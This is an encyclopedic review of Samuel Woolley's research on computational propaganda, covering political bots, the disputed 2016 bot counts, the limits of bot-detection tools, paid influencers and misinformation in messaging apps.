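# Samuel Woolley on computational propaganda, political bots and generative AI

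## Woolley's career and the first research on political bots, 2013 to 2016

Samuel Woolley is an American communication scholar who studies computational propaganda, the use of automation, algorithms and social media to try to manipulate public opinion. He studied anthropology and cultural studies before starting a doctorate in communication at the University of Washington in 2013, which he finished in 2018. His *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (Woolley, 2024) lists the posts he held during and after the doctorate. He was director of research of the Computational Propaganda Research Project at the University of Oxford from 2015 to 2017, then founded the Digital Intelligence Lab at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto. From 2019 to 2024 he taught at the University of Texas at Austin, where he ran a propaganda research lab. Since 2024 he has held a chair in disinformation studies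 at the University of Pittsburgh. He is the first person to hold it, according to the university's *Samuel Woolley* profile.

### What counts as a political bot

A bot is a program that does tasks online automatically, usually tasks that a person would otherwise do by hand. In his literature review *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley (2020) calls "bot" an umbrella term and traces the earliest bots to engineers who needed software for routine network maintenance. Search engines use bots to index the web, and Wikipedia depends on them for routine upkeep. A social bot is a bot that runs a social media account. A political bot is a social bot that someone runs for political ends, often while posing as a person. Woolley and Nick Monaco, a frequent co-author, later wrote *Bots* (2022), a book-length primer on bots of all kinds.

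The definition of computational propaganda has changed over the years. In *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (2016), Woolley and Philip Howard, the sociologist who supervised his doctorate, defined it as an assemblage of "social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" tasked with manipulating public opinion. A year later, their second definition added human curation and specified that the information is misleading. The two definitions cover different cases. Ten thousand bots repeating a true statement would fit the first but probably not the second. Paid staff posting lies by hand would fit the second more easily. *Bots and Computational Propaganda* uses both definitions, in different sections.

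One real account gives a sense of what the researchers were looking at. Frauenfelder, in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*, an interview with Woolley for the Institute for the Future, opens with a Twitter profile called Girl 4 Trump USA. It posted nothing for a week and then averaged 1,289 posts a day, or about one every 67 seconds around the clock. Twitter deleted it after 34,800 posts. Woolley's account of how people build a rudimentary bot of this type comes down to four parts:

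1. **Account.** Someone registers a profile, with a name and a photograph.
2. **Script.** A programmer writes a short program and gives it a stock of ready-made phrases ("What do you think about this?") and links to articles.
3. **Trigger.** The program contains a rule for when to act, such as a timer or the appearance of a new post from a chosen account.
4. **Post.** When the condition holds, the script picks a phrase and a link and sends them to Twitter through its application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software exchanges data with the company's servers. The message then appears on the profile as if someone had typed it.

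A simpler type of bot writes nothing of its own and only retweets, for whoever pays. The owner doesn't need to know how to program, and one of Woolley's interviewees, who had never learned to code, ran his Twitter bots through third-party services. Bots are attractive for their volume. In *Amplify the Party, Suppress the Opposition*, Woolley and Monaco reason that if ten accounts run by people can spread many messages, a thousand automated ones can spread far more. Some of those messages are aimed at a platform's ranking system rather than at people. They raise the counts the system uses, and it then shows the topic to real users.

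Retweet-only accounts do not fit well with the 2016 paper's description of political bots as written "to learn from and mimic real people", because they learn nothing. Such mismatches are common in this field. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), Gorwa and Guilbeault argued that ambiguity about the word "bot" was holding back research and regulation. The first research question in *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025), a study of more than 200 million Twitter users, was still how to define a bot.

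### How the project began

Woolley described how the project began in *Sam Woolley*, a March 2018 interview with the American documentary series Frontline. He had noticed a lot of noise and many suspect accounts on social media while working as an organizing fellow on an Obama campaign, and also during the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street. At first he thought people were creating the accounts to sell things. In 2013, as a new doctoral student, he took the subject to Howard, and the two came up with the term "computational propaganda" for what they were seeing.

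Computer scientists had already published on "astroturfing", the faking of grassroots support, and *Bots and Computational Propaganda* credits that work as foundational. It cites, for example, a 2012 paper by Metaxas and Mustafaraj on suspicious Twitter accounts used to defame a Massachusetts Senate candidate in 2010. Woolley claims only that social scientists had not yet studied the practice or the people behind it.

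Sources give different founding dates because the project started in steps. Woolley's own older biography dates the research from 2013, when he and Howard began asking questions. In September 2014, the National Science Foundation awarded the University of Washington $218,825 to fund the project for two years. The abstract, on CPS-VO's *EAGER* page, proposed fieldwork with the consultants and programmers who make bots to order, followed by a database of political incidents involving bots, and then better detection tools. Woolley was the project manager.

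The idea dates from 2013, the first funded project from 2014 and the Oxford project from 2015. Howard took up a professorship at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2015 and brought a much larger grant from the European Research Council. The award's public abstract, *Computational Propaganda* (Howard, 2018), gives the amount as €1,980,112 over five years from 1 July 2015. The full project description, also titled *Computational Propaganda* (Howard, 2015), lists the Washington grant as the smaller American component, supporting interviews in the Seattle area.

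The term reached academic journals in 2016, when Woolley and Howard's definitions appeared in the introduction to a special section of the *International Journal of Communication*. The section grew out of a workshop in Fukuoka, Japan, that drew 30 submissions. By Woolley's account, few people outside the field paid attention to the research for the first three years. Social media companies shared no data with the team and rarely responded, and when they did, they criticized how the team identified bots. Woolley told Frontline that this criticism was "probably correct in some ways", since the researchers were starting out and did not know the best way to capture the data.

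### "Automating Power"

Woolley's first journal article on the subject, *Automating power* (Woolley, 2016), is based on the incident database that the American grant had promised. He collected the media articles he could find on political bots and ran a content analysis, reading each one against a fixed set of categories. The unit of analysis was the event, a reported deployment of bots somewhere in the world. For each event, he coded how the operators had used the bots, what the bots could do and the history of the case.

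Political bots had three main uses. Politicians bought or built them to inflate their follower counts and look popular. Political actors used them to flood news streams with spam, which made it harder for opponents to communicate. Regimes used them to spread their own propaganda. Militaries and firms under government contract also used bots.

The early cases came from both democracies and autocracies. In *Bad News Bots*, a short article for the website TechPresident, Woolley and Howard named Russia, Mexico, China, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries where political actors had used bots. In the Frontline interview, Woolley added Turkey, Ecuador and South Korea.

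A data set built from news reports can establish that a practice exists in many places, which was worth establishing in 2016, but it is a poor guide to how common the practice is. It includes a case only if a journalist noticed it and a news outlet published it. Countries with a curious press will therefore appear to have more political bots than countries without one, and operators skilled enough to avoid notice will be missing. The data also depend on how the original journalist decided that an account was automated. Woolley described the result as an outline of a global phenomenon, which seems a fair description.

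### Talking to the people who build bots

Woolley's main contribution to the early project was fieldwork. "I don't crunch numbers," he told Frontline. His method is called network ethnography, a term Howard had coined for his own research on campaigns. The researcher observes designers at work, examines their software as an artifact, and follows both across the many online and offline places where a campaign happens.

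Woolley's dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), gives the fullest description of his fieldwork. It draws on more than nine months in and around the 2016 American presidential campaign and over 40 interviews. He knocked on doors for Bernie Sanders in New York, made calls for Hillary Clinton in Detroit, and went twice to Donald Trump's campaign headquarters, where staff turned him away both times. For each interview he obtained consent, recorded the conversation unless the person objected, took notes and wrote a memo on its themes. He gave every informant a pseudonym.

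Woolley took months to find his first bot makers. He began with people who built bots for comedy or social criticism, and they pointed him towards firms that were less open about their work. In Turkey he spoke to two people whom others had identified as the main bot builders, one for the opposition and one for Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party. He found that both sides regarded the practice as fairly legitimate.

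That is a finding no collection of tweets could have produced. Traffic data can show that an account posts every minute and repeats the same link. It cannot show who paid, what they wanted or whether they thought they were doing anything wrong, and purpose is the very thing that separates a political bot from any other bot in Woolley's definitions. Several of the interviews bear on this:

- An American who had worked on political campaigns said the aim was to make a topic look so popular that news organizations could not resist covering it. On this account the voters reading Twitter were a secondary audience.
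- A builder with the pseudonym Mayer could run several thousand accounts on Twitter but was lucky to keep 15 going on Facebook. When Facebook caught her bots, it suggested that she convert them into pages, where it allowed more automation.
- Howard told the journalist Lucas Laursen that operators mostly rent bot networks out and do not sell them, because an older profile with varied activity is better at escaping detection and so gains value with age.

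The method also has clear weaknesses. Woolley could not estimate how many campaigns used bots from forty-odd interviews spread across campaign staff, journalists and private citizens. He relied on bot builders to introduce him to other builders, which favored people who knew each other and liked to talk. Consultants who sell influence have a commercial reason to exaggerate it, and he had no platform records to check their stories against. He reports that informants regularly contradicted each other, and that he compared their versions with online material from several sources. Because pseudonyms protect the informants' identities, other scholars cannot go back to them.

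The dissertation examines the impact that builders *believed* their bots had, which is a separate question from the impact the bots actually had. Press coverage was often less careful about this distinction. *Bots and Computational Propaganda* concedes that research demonstrating large offline effects "remains slim".

### The bot as proxy, and bots for civic ends

The interviews also led to a theory, which Woolley and the communication researcher Samantha Shorey set out in a 2018 chapter, "The bot proxy", for which *Bots and Computational Propaganda* also credits Howard. Builders repeatedly described their bots as connected to themselves yet separate. The chapter calls such a bot a proxy. It stands in for its maker and mostly does what its maker wants, but it operates among other users, other bots and ranking algorithms, and may produce something its maker never planned. Microsoft's Tay,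 a Twitter chatbot that the company built to learn from other users, is the usual example of how badly this can go.

A case from the Oxford project shows why it is hard to classify some accounts as either bot or human. The team had reported a set of accounts as bots or highly automated. An American developer behind one of them wrote to Woolley to object that he was a person who used software to keep his profile active at all hours. The account had produced hundreds of thousands of messages. Woolley concluded that the software generated the posts but that they expressed the man's own views.

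The proxy idea doesn't fully settle who is responsible for what a bot does. Woolley holds makers responsible "to a degree" and raises but does not resolve the legal problem of a learning bot that does something unexpected. This is less of a problem for the scripted accounts of 2016, because an owner can hardly claim to be surprised by a program that picks from a list of phrases.

If a bot acts for somebody, the objection should be to what that person does with it, so Woolley thinks it is a mistake to call for a ban on all bots from a site like Twitter. His main example is a bot built by a Chicago educator and software engineer whom he calls Pan. It takes facts about nuclear weapons and disarmament from an open database and posts them to more than 50,000 followers. It matters to Woolley that the account is designed to be openly a bot and to post established facts. *Bots and Computational Propaganda*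 adds other examples, including the *Los Angeles Times*'s Quake Bot, which writes and publishes stories automatically, and Politibot, which sent news to readers on the messaging app Telegram during the 2016 Spanish election.

Openness does not make a bot neutral, though. The special section Woolley edited with Howard included a study by Ford, Puschmann and Dubois of bots that announce government employees' edits to Wikipedia. They found that these bots, which people tend to see as plain transparency tools, gave a negatively skewed picture of what governments contribute. Pan, a bot maker himself, made the similar point that users take a bot for a mechanical functionary and so miss the bias its maker put in.

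Woolley's work had been cited 4,028 times by December 2024, according to his CV, with 3,430 of those citations since 2019. Many researchers, however, prefer terms such as "information operations" or "influence operations" to "computational propaganda" for much the same activity. The Oxford project continues as the Programme on Democracy and Technology. Howard later helped establish the International Panel on the Information Environment, a global scientific body. Woolley is also affiliated with the panel.

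## Counting bots in the 2016 votes, and the dispute over the counts

The Oxford team had learned from interviews why people ran political bots, but not how much of the political traffic on Twitter came from them. In 2016 the team tried to estimate that share, first for the British referendum on leaving the European Union and then for the American presidential election. It published the results as data memos, short papers released quickly and without peer review. The counts drew press attention and, later, much criticism.

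### How the memos worked

The procedure hardly changed from memo to memo. The team listed hashtags, assigned each to a side or to a neutral group, and collected tweets containing them through Twitter's free streaming service, which supplied at most one percent of all public tweets at a given moment. The team then counted posts per account and labeled an account "highly automated" if it averaged at least 50 tweets a day on the tracked hashtags. Finally, it calculated how much of each side's traffic came from those accounts.

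Howard and Bence Kollanyi, then a doctoral student in sociology at Corvinus University, studied the Brexit referendum in *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (2016). Woolley did not work on that paper but joined them for the memos on the US election. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) covered the vote and compared it with the three televised debates. They had already published a memo on each debate.

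| Event | Sample dates, 2016 | Tweets collected | Share from highly automated accounts | Ratio of highly automated tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit referendum | 5–12 June | 1.5 million | 14.0% | 3.5 Leave to 1 Remain |
| First debate | 26–29 September | 9.0 million | 23.3% | 4.4 Trump to 1 Clinton |
| Second debate | 9–12 October | 11.5 million | 26.1% | 4.2 Trump to 1 Clinton |
| Third debate | 19–22 October | 10.0 million | 27.2% | 6.9 Trump to 1 Clinton |
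| Election | 1–9 November | 19.4 million | 17.9% | 4.9 Trump to 1 Clinton |

The ratios make automation look more lopsided than it was. In the Brexit sample, highly automated accounts produced 15.1 percent of the tweets that used only Remain hashtags and 14.7 percent of those that used only Leave hashtags. Leave had more automated tweets because it had more tweets overall. The rates did differ in the American election sample, where highly automated accounts produced 22.9 percent of pro-Trump traffic and 13.6 percent of pro-Clinton traffic. But pro-Trump tweets outnumbered pro-Clinton ones by nearly three to one, so most of the five-to-one ratio in automated tweets would have been there even if both sides had automated equally. The "pro-Clinton" label is also loose, since the team counted the hashtag #Hillary as pro-Clinton whatever the tweet said about her.

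Only 4,160 of the 3.7 million accounts produced that 17.9 percent, and the busiest 20 averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day.

Bot counts alone could not support some of the conclusions drawn from them. Kollanyi and colleagues called the use of automated accounts "deliberate and strategic", partly because activity fell after the election, though their sample ended the day after the vote. They also reported, in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Third U.S. Presidential Debate*, that highly automated pro-Trump accounts began posting hours before the debate started. Early posting is consistent with a programmer's plan, but an excited supporter might also post early.

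### What a threshold of 50 tweets a day gets wrong

A retired Trump supporter who was awake for 16 hours a day and retweeted a #MAGA post about every 19 minutes would post 50 times a day, or 450 times over the nine days of the election sample, and would count as a highly automated account. A program that posted once an hour, day and night, would post 216 times in the same period and count as an ordinary user. A bot owner could easily stay under the threshold by splitting posts among several accounts. Girl 4 Trump USA posted 1,289 times a day, but if that output had been spread evenly over 27 accounts, none of them would have been above the threshold.

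According to the memos themselves, very active people might reach the threshold, especially by retweeting, and some bots post only occasionally. Howard sent messages to suspected bots accusing them of being bots, and he said in Laursen's article *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People* that once in a while a human wrote back to object. MediaWell, a research review from the Social Science Research Council, lists Howard and Kollanyi's rule among simple activity rules that researchers have disputed.

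Such qualifications tend to be overlooked. Howard and Kollanyi reported that fewer than 2,000 accounts, each with at least 100 Brexit tweets in the week (about 14 a day), produced 32 percent of the traffic, but they added that most of these accounts were not bots. Three years later, *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) put the share of Brexit content from political bots at almost one-third, apparently from a misreading of this figure.

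### Woolley and Guilbeault's study of the American election

*Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2017) was Woolley's own attempt to measure influence. It combined his campaign fieldwork with a network analysis of Twitter. The study was part of a series on nine countries, which Woolley and Howard turned into a book in 2018.

The fieldwork half is mostly about Americans. Jane, a pseudonymous informant who worked for the Republican National Committee, said that campaigns at every level used bots, which she called "a common tactic", but she thought they were a waste of money. In April 2016 the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 accounts that he believed were automated. They were urging people to report Ted Cruz's campaign to the Federal Communications Commission over its automated phone calls. In a month they had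 sent nearly 2 million tweets, including advertisements and 400,000 messages about Trump. That mix would fit Howard's remark that operators rent their networks out, although Woolley and Guilbeault describe the accounts as purpose-built.

Woolley and Guilbeault concluded that bots built by ordinary citizens "probably accounted for the largest spread of propaganda" in the election, an unusual emphasis when so much of the discussion was about Russia. The interviews show that domestic campaigners, contractors and hobbyists used bots, but they can't show that these people spread more propaganda than foreign operators, because nobody had sorted the bots by owner. Later in the same paper, Woolley and Guilbeault write that it is unknown who was responsible, and they list Russian hackers and rogue campaigners alongside everyday citizens.

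For the network half, they collected about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users between 1 and 11 November 2016. They identified bots with BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, instead of the 50-a-day rule. This machine-learning tool compares more than 1,000 features of an account with those of accounts people have already labeled human or bot. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and they treated any account scoring over 0.5 as a bot. Many accounts were private or no longer existed, so the tool could score only 157,504 of them. Of those, 15,805, or about 10 percent, scored above 0.5.

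They then looked at where these accounts sat in the network of retweets, using several measures:

- They linked users who had retweeted each other and repeatedly stripped away those with the fewest links, a method called k-core decomposition, to find the densely connected core. The largest connected network had 38,306 users, of whom 3,517 were bots by the tool's score. Nearly a third of those bots were in the layers where every user had at least ten links.
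- They calculated betweenness centrality, which is how often a user lies on the shortest path between two other users and so can pass information between them. On this measure 204 bots scored above the average for all users.
- They counted people who retweeted bots, and found 15,904 of them retweeting 695 bots.
- They compared the largest groups of bots retweeting one another. The one around Trump hashtags had 944 members and was more tightly knit than chance would predict. The one around Clinton hashtags had 264 and was not.

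Woolley and Guilbeault took this as confirmation that bots "reached positions of measurable influence". That conclusion seems too strong. Bots made up about 9 percent of the connected network and 10 percent of all the accounts scored, so they were no more common among well-connected users than elsewhere. Being in a position to spread a message also doesn't show that a bot spread one. One of the five bots that people retweeted most was @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's own account. Woolley and Guilbeault counted it as a bot even though they acknowledge that the tool often mistakes organizations for bots and give @BarackObama as an example.

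A larger problem is that the study's count is far higher than the election memo's, though Woolley co-wrote both and both cover Twitter in the first days of November 2016. The memo's method classed about 0.1 percent of accounts as highly automated, while BotOrNot classed 10 percent as bots. The samples differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of roughly ninety times, so the two methods must be measuring largely different things.

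### The critics of bot detection

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that people had already identified as human or bot, including members of Congress, German members of parliament and openly declared bots. They recorded the scores daily for three months in 2019. They found that if 15 percent of Twitter accounts are bots, as the tool's makers had estimated, about 41 percent of the accounts flagged at a strict threshold of 0.76 would be human. At that threshold, the tool would also miss about 80 percent of the bots.

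A tool can have an error rate like this even if it seldom mistakes people for bots. Among 100,000 accounts there would be 15,000 bots, of which the tool finds 3,000. It wrongly flags only about 2.5 percent of the 85,000 humans, but that is some 2,100 people. If bots were 5 percent of accounts instead, the same tool would flag about 1,000 bots and 2,300 people. The share of flagged accounts that belong to people rises as bots become rarer.

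The tool did much better at telling American politicians from bots than German ones, but this offers limited reassurance about a study of an American election. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, had run members of Congress through the tool in April 2018, and it classed 47 percent of them as bots at the 0.5 threshold that Woolley and Guilbeault used. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the tool's makers had added the politicians to its training data in the meantime.

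Their main contribution was to check flagged accounts by hand. They repeated a study of the followers of German political parties, read the tweets of 109 accounts that the tool scored as bots, and found that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. Long inactivity was another common reason for a high score, which is nearly the opposite of what the Oxford threshold flags. They then checked 121 supposed bots from a study of vaccine tweets and found that 116 were people or organizations with no sign of automation, many of them doctors and scientists. The other five used some automation, for things like job listings and links about pitbulls.

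Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that such counts are circular, because choosing a sensible threshold requires some idea of how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of the German followers classified as bots from 52 to 67 percent.

This undermines the 10 percent figure and everything Woolley and Guilbeault built on it. Gallwitz and Kreil go further and say they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Their samples can't support that claim, because finding none among 109 accounts is still compatible with up to about 3 percent of flagged accounts being real bots, or thousands of the 270,572 accounts the tool flagged. Ruffini's list is better evidence than any score, because he named the accounts and hundreds of them had posted the same sentence. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social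 Bots Research* (2023) makes a milder argument that over-generalized results and poorly understood methods have hurt the credibility of misinformation research, and that researchers should fix these problems.

### Whether the bots mattered

Even a perfect count of bots would not show how much they mattered. Their share of traffic doesn't show how many undecided voters saw a tweet or changed their minds. As Jane told Woolley, "likes and retweets don't equal votes". In *Network Propaganda*, Benkler, Faris and Roberts (2018) studied millions of news stories along with social media shares, television and YouTube, and disputed the common view that new technology and foreign manipulation had decided the 2016 election. They put more weight on a "propaganda feedback loop" in American conservative media, which had developed since the 1970s and pushed center-right outlets and politicians to the margins.

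Woolley and Guilbeault replied that this was a straw man. Their claim was that bots influence which political information circulates, through trending lists and press coverage. Woolley later built a theory of manufactured consensus around this idea. The reply is reasonable, and it makes their account easier to reconcile with *Network Propaganda*, since this kind of amplification needs news outlets willing to cover what bots promote. But Woolley and Guilbeault did not measure whether journalists covered anything because bots had promoted it.

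A 2026 study from Clemson University comes closer to a test. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present an interview with two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The study followed 11 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had spread over a year and a half. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X (formerly Twitter) containing both words and compare their share before and after the story appeared. They did not need to decide whether any account was a bot. In the week after its release, a story made up on average about 8 percent of all talk about Zelenskyy on X. The researchers also tracked Google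 searches related to the stories.

That is good support for the view that a campaign can change what people talk about without persuading them of anything, but weaker support for the claims about 2016. The stories were well documented, and including stories that got little attention would probably have lowered the average. A keyword count can also include people who repeat a story to mock or debunk it. Linvill gives much of the credit to influencers, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, describes a mixture of bot accounts, pro-Kremlin influencers and fake news sites, so we can't tell how much of the 8 percent was due to bots.

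People still attribute more to bots than the evidence supports. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian company Yandex, widely shared posts claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views in total. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, checked the claim in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found no notable drop. AfD-related accounts published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier, and their Sunday count had recently moved by as much as 38 percent. The chart that most people cited measured automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the indexing bot for Yandex's search engine, whose activity had dropped but which had never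 posted about politics.

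## From bots to the people behind them, 2018 to 2023

After Oxford, Woolley focused less on counting bots and more on the people around them, starting with those whom online campaigns attack. His Digital Intelligence Lab at the Institute for the Future studied the 2018 US midterm elections through eight social and issue groups, including Muslim Americans, Latinos, moderate Republicans, Black women who own guns, and campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate. In *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, Joseff and Woolley (2019) say they looked where possible for authors who represented the groups they wrote about. Katie Joseff co-wrote much of his later research.

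The case studies describe political trolling, censorship by bots and harassment within the groups. Institute for the Future's *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, a summary of the series, reports that the attacks made people less willing to take part in public life, and that these groups suffered disproportionately. Fieldwork can support the first finding, because people can describe what drove them away, but the second requires a comparison with groups the lab did not study. Boing Boing (2018) quotes a related study of Jewish Americans, which analysed 7.5 million tweets from late August to mid-September 2018 and found that up to 30 percent of the accounts using derogatory terms appeared highly automated. That estimate is open to the same doubts as the 2016 bot counts.

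### "The Reality Game"

Woolley's first book for general readers, *The Reality Game* (2020), was largely about what would come next. The publisher's description, PublicAffairs' *The Reality Game by Samuel Woolley* (2020), lists humanlike voice systems, virtual reality and deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of people saying or doing things they never did. In an excerpt and interview in The Economist's *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back*, Woolley expected operators to make their bots behave more like people and their staff behave more like bots, to confuse the systems that look for either. He also expected deepfakes to spread as they got cheaper, though at the time people were doctoring many viral clips with basic software such as iMovie.

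He also predicted that Russia would probably target the Democrats in 2020 and exploit the split between the party's center and its left, perhaps sending votes to an independent such as Howard Schultz. Schultz had already ruled out a run by the time the book appeared.

The book's main claim is that the danger lies with people who misuse tools or build them carelessly. OODA Loop's *We’re fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI* (2020) reports that Woolley was less afraid of humanlike machines than of humans who are not smart about building them. In an extract for MIT Technology Review, he disputed the common belief that advanced AI was behind the political bots of the time (Woolley (2020), in *We’re fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI*). The claim is a useful corrective, but it is in some tension with the forecasts, since cheap deepfakes would matter by letting the same people do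 things they previously could not afford.

Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that AI would lead the fight against digital propaganda. Woolley doubted that it could do so alone. He told The Economist that "we don't want to fight noise with more noise", and he worried that somebody would use defensive tools to do harm. He still saw some use for automation, since groups in Mexico and Ukraine had used bots to expose malicious bots. He wanted human judgment alongside the software, and teaching that addresses the causes of polarization and hate.

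Open Letters Review's *The Reality Game by Samuel Woolley* praised the book's optimism about solutions. The book's account of the harm is less well supported. In the excerpt, Woolley says that Trump's inflated follower numbers "created a bandwagon effect among actual voters", but in the interview printed below it, he says that effects on voting are difficult to measure.

### "Manufacturing Consensus"

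That bandwagon effect is the subject of *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023), the academic book that grew out of Woolley's dissertation. In *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he said he had spoken to bot makers, publicists and political operatives in North America, Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, and that his lab had interviewed party workers in India. Before 2016, many informants were proud of gaming the system and happy to talk. Later he had to look for former campaign staff on LinkedIn, and he also interviewed former social media employees and people in prison for this kind of work. Park's (2026) review of the book, *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, highlights Carlos Merlo, known as the "King of Mexican Fake News", and "Hernan", who rents out the profiles of rising influencers to political campaigns.

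The title adapts *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that five filters, among them ownership and advertising, constrain what the news media report. Woolley adds a sixth, the anonymous and automated manipulation of social media. It works in steps:

1. **Fake popularity.** Operators use bots, paid influencers or sock puppets (fake accounts that people run by hand) to raise the count of likes, shares or posts.
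2. **Trending lists.** The platform's ranking system reads the activity as public interest and shows the topic to people outside the campaign.
3. **Press coverage.** Journalists who look to trends for stories report on it, which gives it legitimacy.
4. **Real followers.** People who now believe that the idea is popular take it up, and their own posts raise the counts further.

Woolley's example is the rumor that David Hogg, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, was an actor. Bots and sock puppets pushed it, it reached the top of YouTube's trending list, and several news outlets then covered it. The order of events is clear, but it doesn't establish that the bots were necessary, since conspiracy theories about shootings also spread among people who sincerely believe them.

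Woolley would rather study propaganda's effects on particular groups than ask whether it changed votes, which he thinks is the wrong question and unanswerable on anonymous platforms. He told Hendrix that journalists and activists in Turkey, Libya and Myanmar have left platforms or suffered mental health problems after coordinated attacks. This focus is sensible, and these harms don't depend on anyone changing their mind. But they differ from the harm in the four steps, the last of which requires real people to be influenced, so he can't rely on that influence and also set aside measuring it.

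Park objects that Woolley does not quantify bot activity, so readers can't compare the size of these campaigns with that of genuine political movements. Park suggests combining the anecdotes with bot-detection data. The objection is fair, but given the error rates of the detection tools, their data might make the account more precise without making it much more accurate. Park also finds little in the book on TikTok, generative AI and encrypted messaging.

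### Paying ordinary people to post

By then, political campaigns were paying real people to do some of what bots had done, including nano-influencers, ordinary users with fewer than 10,000 followers, many of whom may know them offline. Goodwin, Woolley and Joseff (2020), in *Social Media Influencers and the 2020 U.S. Election*, found that campaigns valued nano-influencers because their followers trust them and share a town or an interest with them. One Democratic strategist told the researchers, "We're obsessed." Platforms also have more trouble detecting and removing real people's accounts than bots.

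*Political Relational Influencers* (Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest description of the interviews. Between April 2020 and February 2021, the team spoke to 18 people in the United States: five influencer-marketing executives, four political marketing strategists, four influencers, two journalists, two academics and a former member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates political advertising.

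Recruitment usually began with a profile of the ideal messenger for a chosen audience. Firms collected people's age, location, follower count and favorite topics from websites, and looked for those who matched the profile. One group built a database of several hundred thousand influencers. A campaign could then invite bids through an online marketplace or write to people directly. Afterwards the firm recorded how well each post did and used the results to pick influencers for the next campaign.

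One executive said that ten people with 100,000 followers each might cost the same as one person with 3 million, but gave ten times the chance of a viral post. On those figures the ten reach only a third of the audience, so the campaign must be paying for trust and for the extra chances of a viral post.

Cash mattered less than one might expect. A few of the smaller influencers had been paid about $100 a post, a handful of times. The larger ones got meetings with candidates and other perks, and most said they posted out of conviction. But the sample included only four influencers, too few to show much about the trade as a whole, and people who accept money for political posts have an obvious reason to stress their sincerity.

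Disclosure rules missed most political work by influencers. The FEC had issued no rules on Instagram influencers, and from July to December 2020 it lacked the quorum to change its rules. Platforms had stricter rules for political advertisements, but these did not cover influencers whom campaigns paid off the platform. Campaigns could also hide payments behind subcontractors, and influencers who got only a T-shirt and a photograph with the candidate had no obvious payment to declare. One executive described turning down a representative of the Turkish government who wanted American influencers to support Erdoğan and would not say where the money came from.

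People in the business call this "virtual door-knocking". Goodwin and colleagues reply that a canvasser reaches one household at a time and gains trust by naming the campaign, whereas an influencer gains it by seeming independent. They call the practice computational propaganda "by other means". This is a much broader use of the term, because people write and publish the posts themselves. The practice is related because coordinated posting can manipulate a ranking system just as bots do.

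### Encrypted messaging and diaspora communities

In India, Woolley's lab found large numbers of people doing similar work in private chats. Volunteers for Narendra Modi's party, the BJP, used racks of phones to post in WhatsApp groups they belonged to. WhatsApp later limited how often users could forward a message, to slow the spread of false claims. Informants told the lab that the limit helped the BJP because the party already had people in what they said were millions of groups, so it did not need forwarding, while its newer rivals did. The number may be exaggerated, but the advantage is plausible.

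Woolley (2022) told Congress that his team had begun to focus on propaganda aimed at communities of color and diaspora communities in the United States. One reason to study these communities is their use of WhatsApp. Pew Research figures cited by Tech Policy Press show that 46 percent of Latinos use it, compared with 23 percent of Black people and 16 percent of white people.

*I Don't Even Watch News (Voluntarily) on WeChat*, by Mimizuka, Glover and colleagues, draws on 61 interviews with Chinese, Indian and Mexican Americans in Texas. The participants did not go to messaging apps for news, but they came across news and misinformation there because of their social ties to the people in their chats. Leaving a family group to avoid a relative's rumors could presumably strain relationships in a way that unfollowing a stranger would not.

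Ozawa, Woolley and Lukito (2024), in *Taking the power back*, combined 12 interviews with leaders of Latino and Asian community organizations and a computer-assisted analysis of 450,300 messages. They found misinformation moving between YouTube and messaging apps, especially WhatsApp and Telegram, so a study of one platform alone will miss part of the route. Even a large collection of messages can include only chats that researchers can enter, which may differ from private family groups. "Encrypted messaging app" is also a loose label in this research, because neither Telegram's ordinary chats nor WeChat has the end-to-end encryption that keeps a provider from reading messages.

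The same apps also benefit the people who use them. Drawing on 71 interviews, Trauthig and Woolley (2025) argue in *On WhatsApp I say what I want* that diaspora communities use the apps to build "counterpublics", places for discussion outside the mainstream. In a Miami Herald article, Trauthig and Woolley add that skepticism towards official news sources sometimes makes these communities more vulnerable to misinformation.

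### The demand side

Such skepticism helps explain why people look for alternatives to the news. Writing for the ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, Woolley called for research on both the supply of disinformation and the demand for it. Supply covers who funds and runs a campaign, and demand covers what the audience wants from it and how it affects them. He conducted his largest study of demand with psychologists at Stanford.

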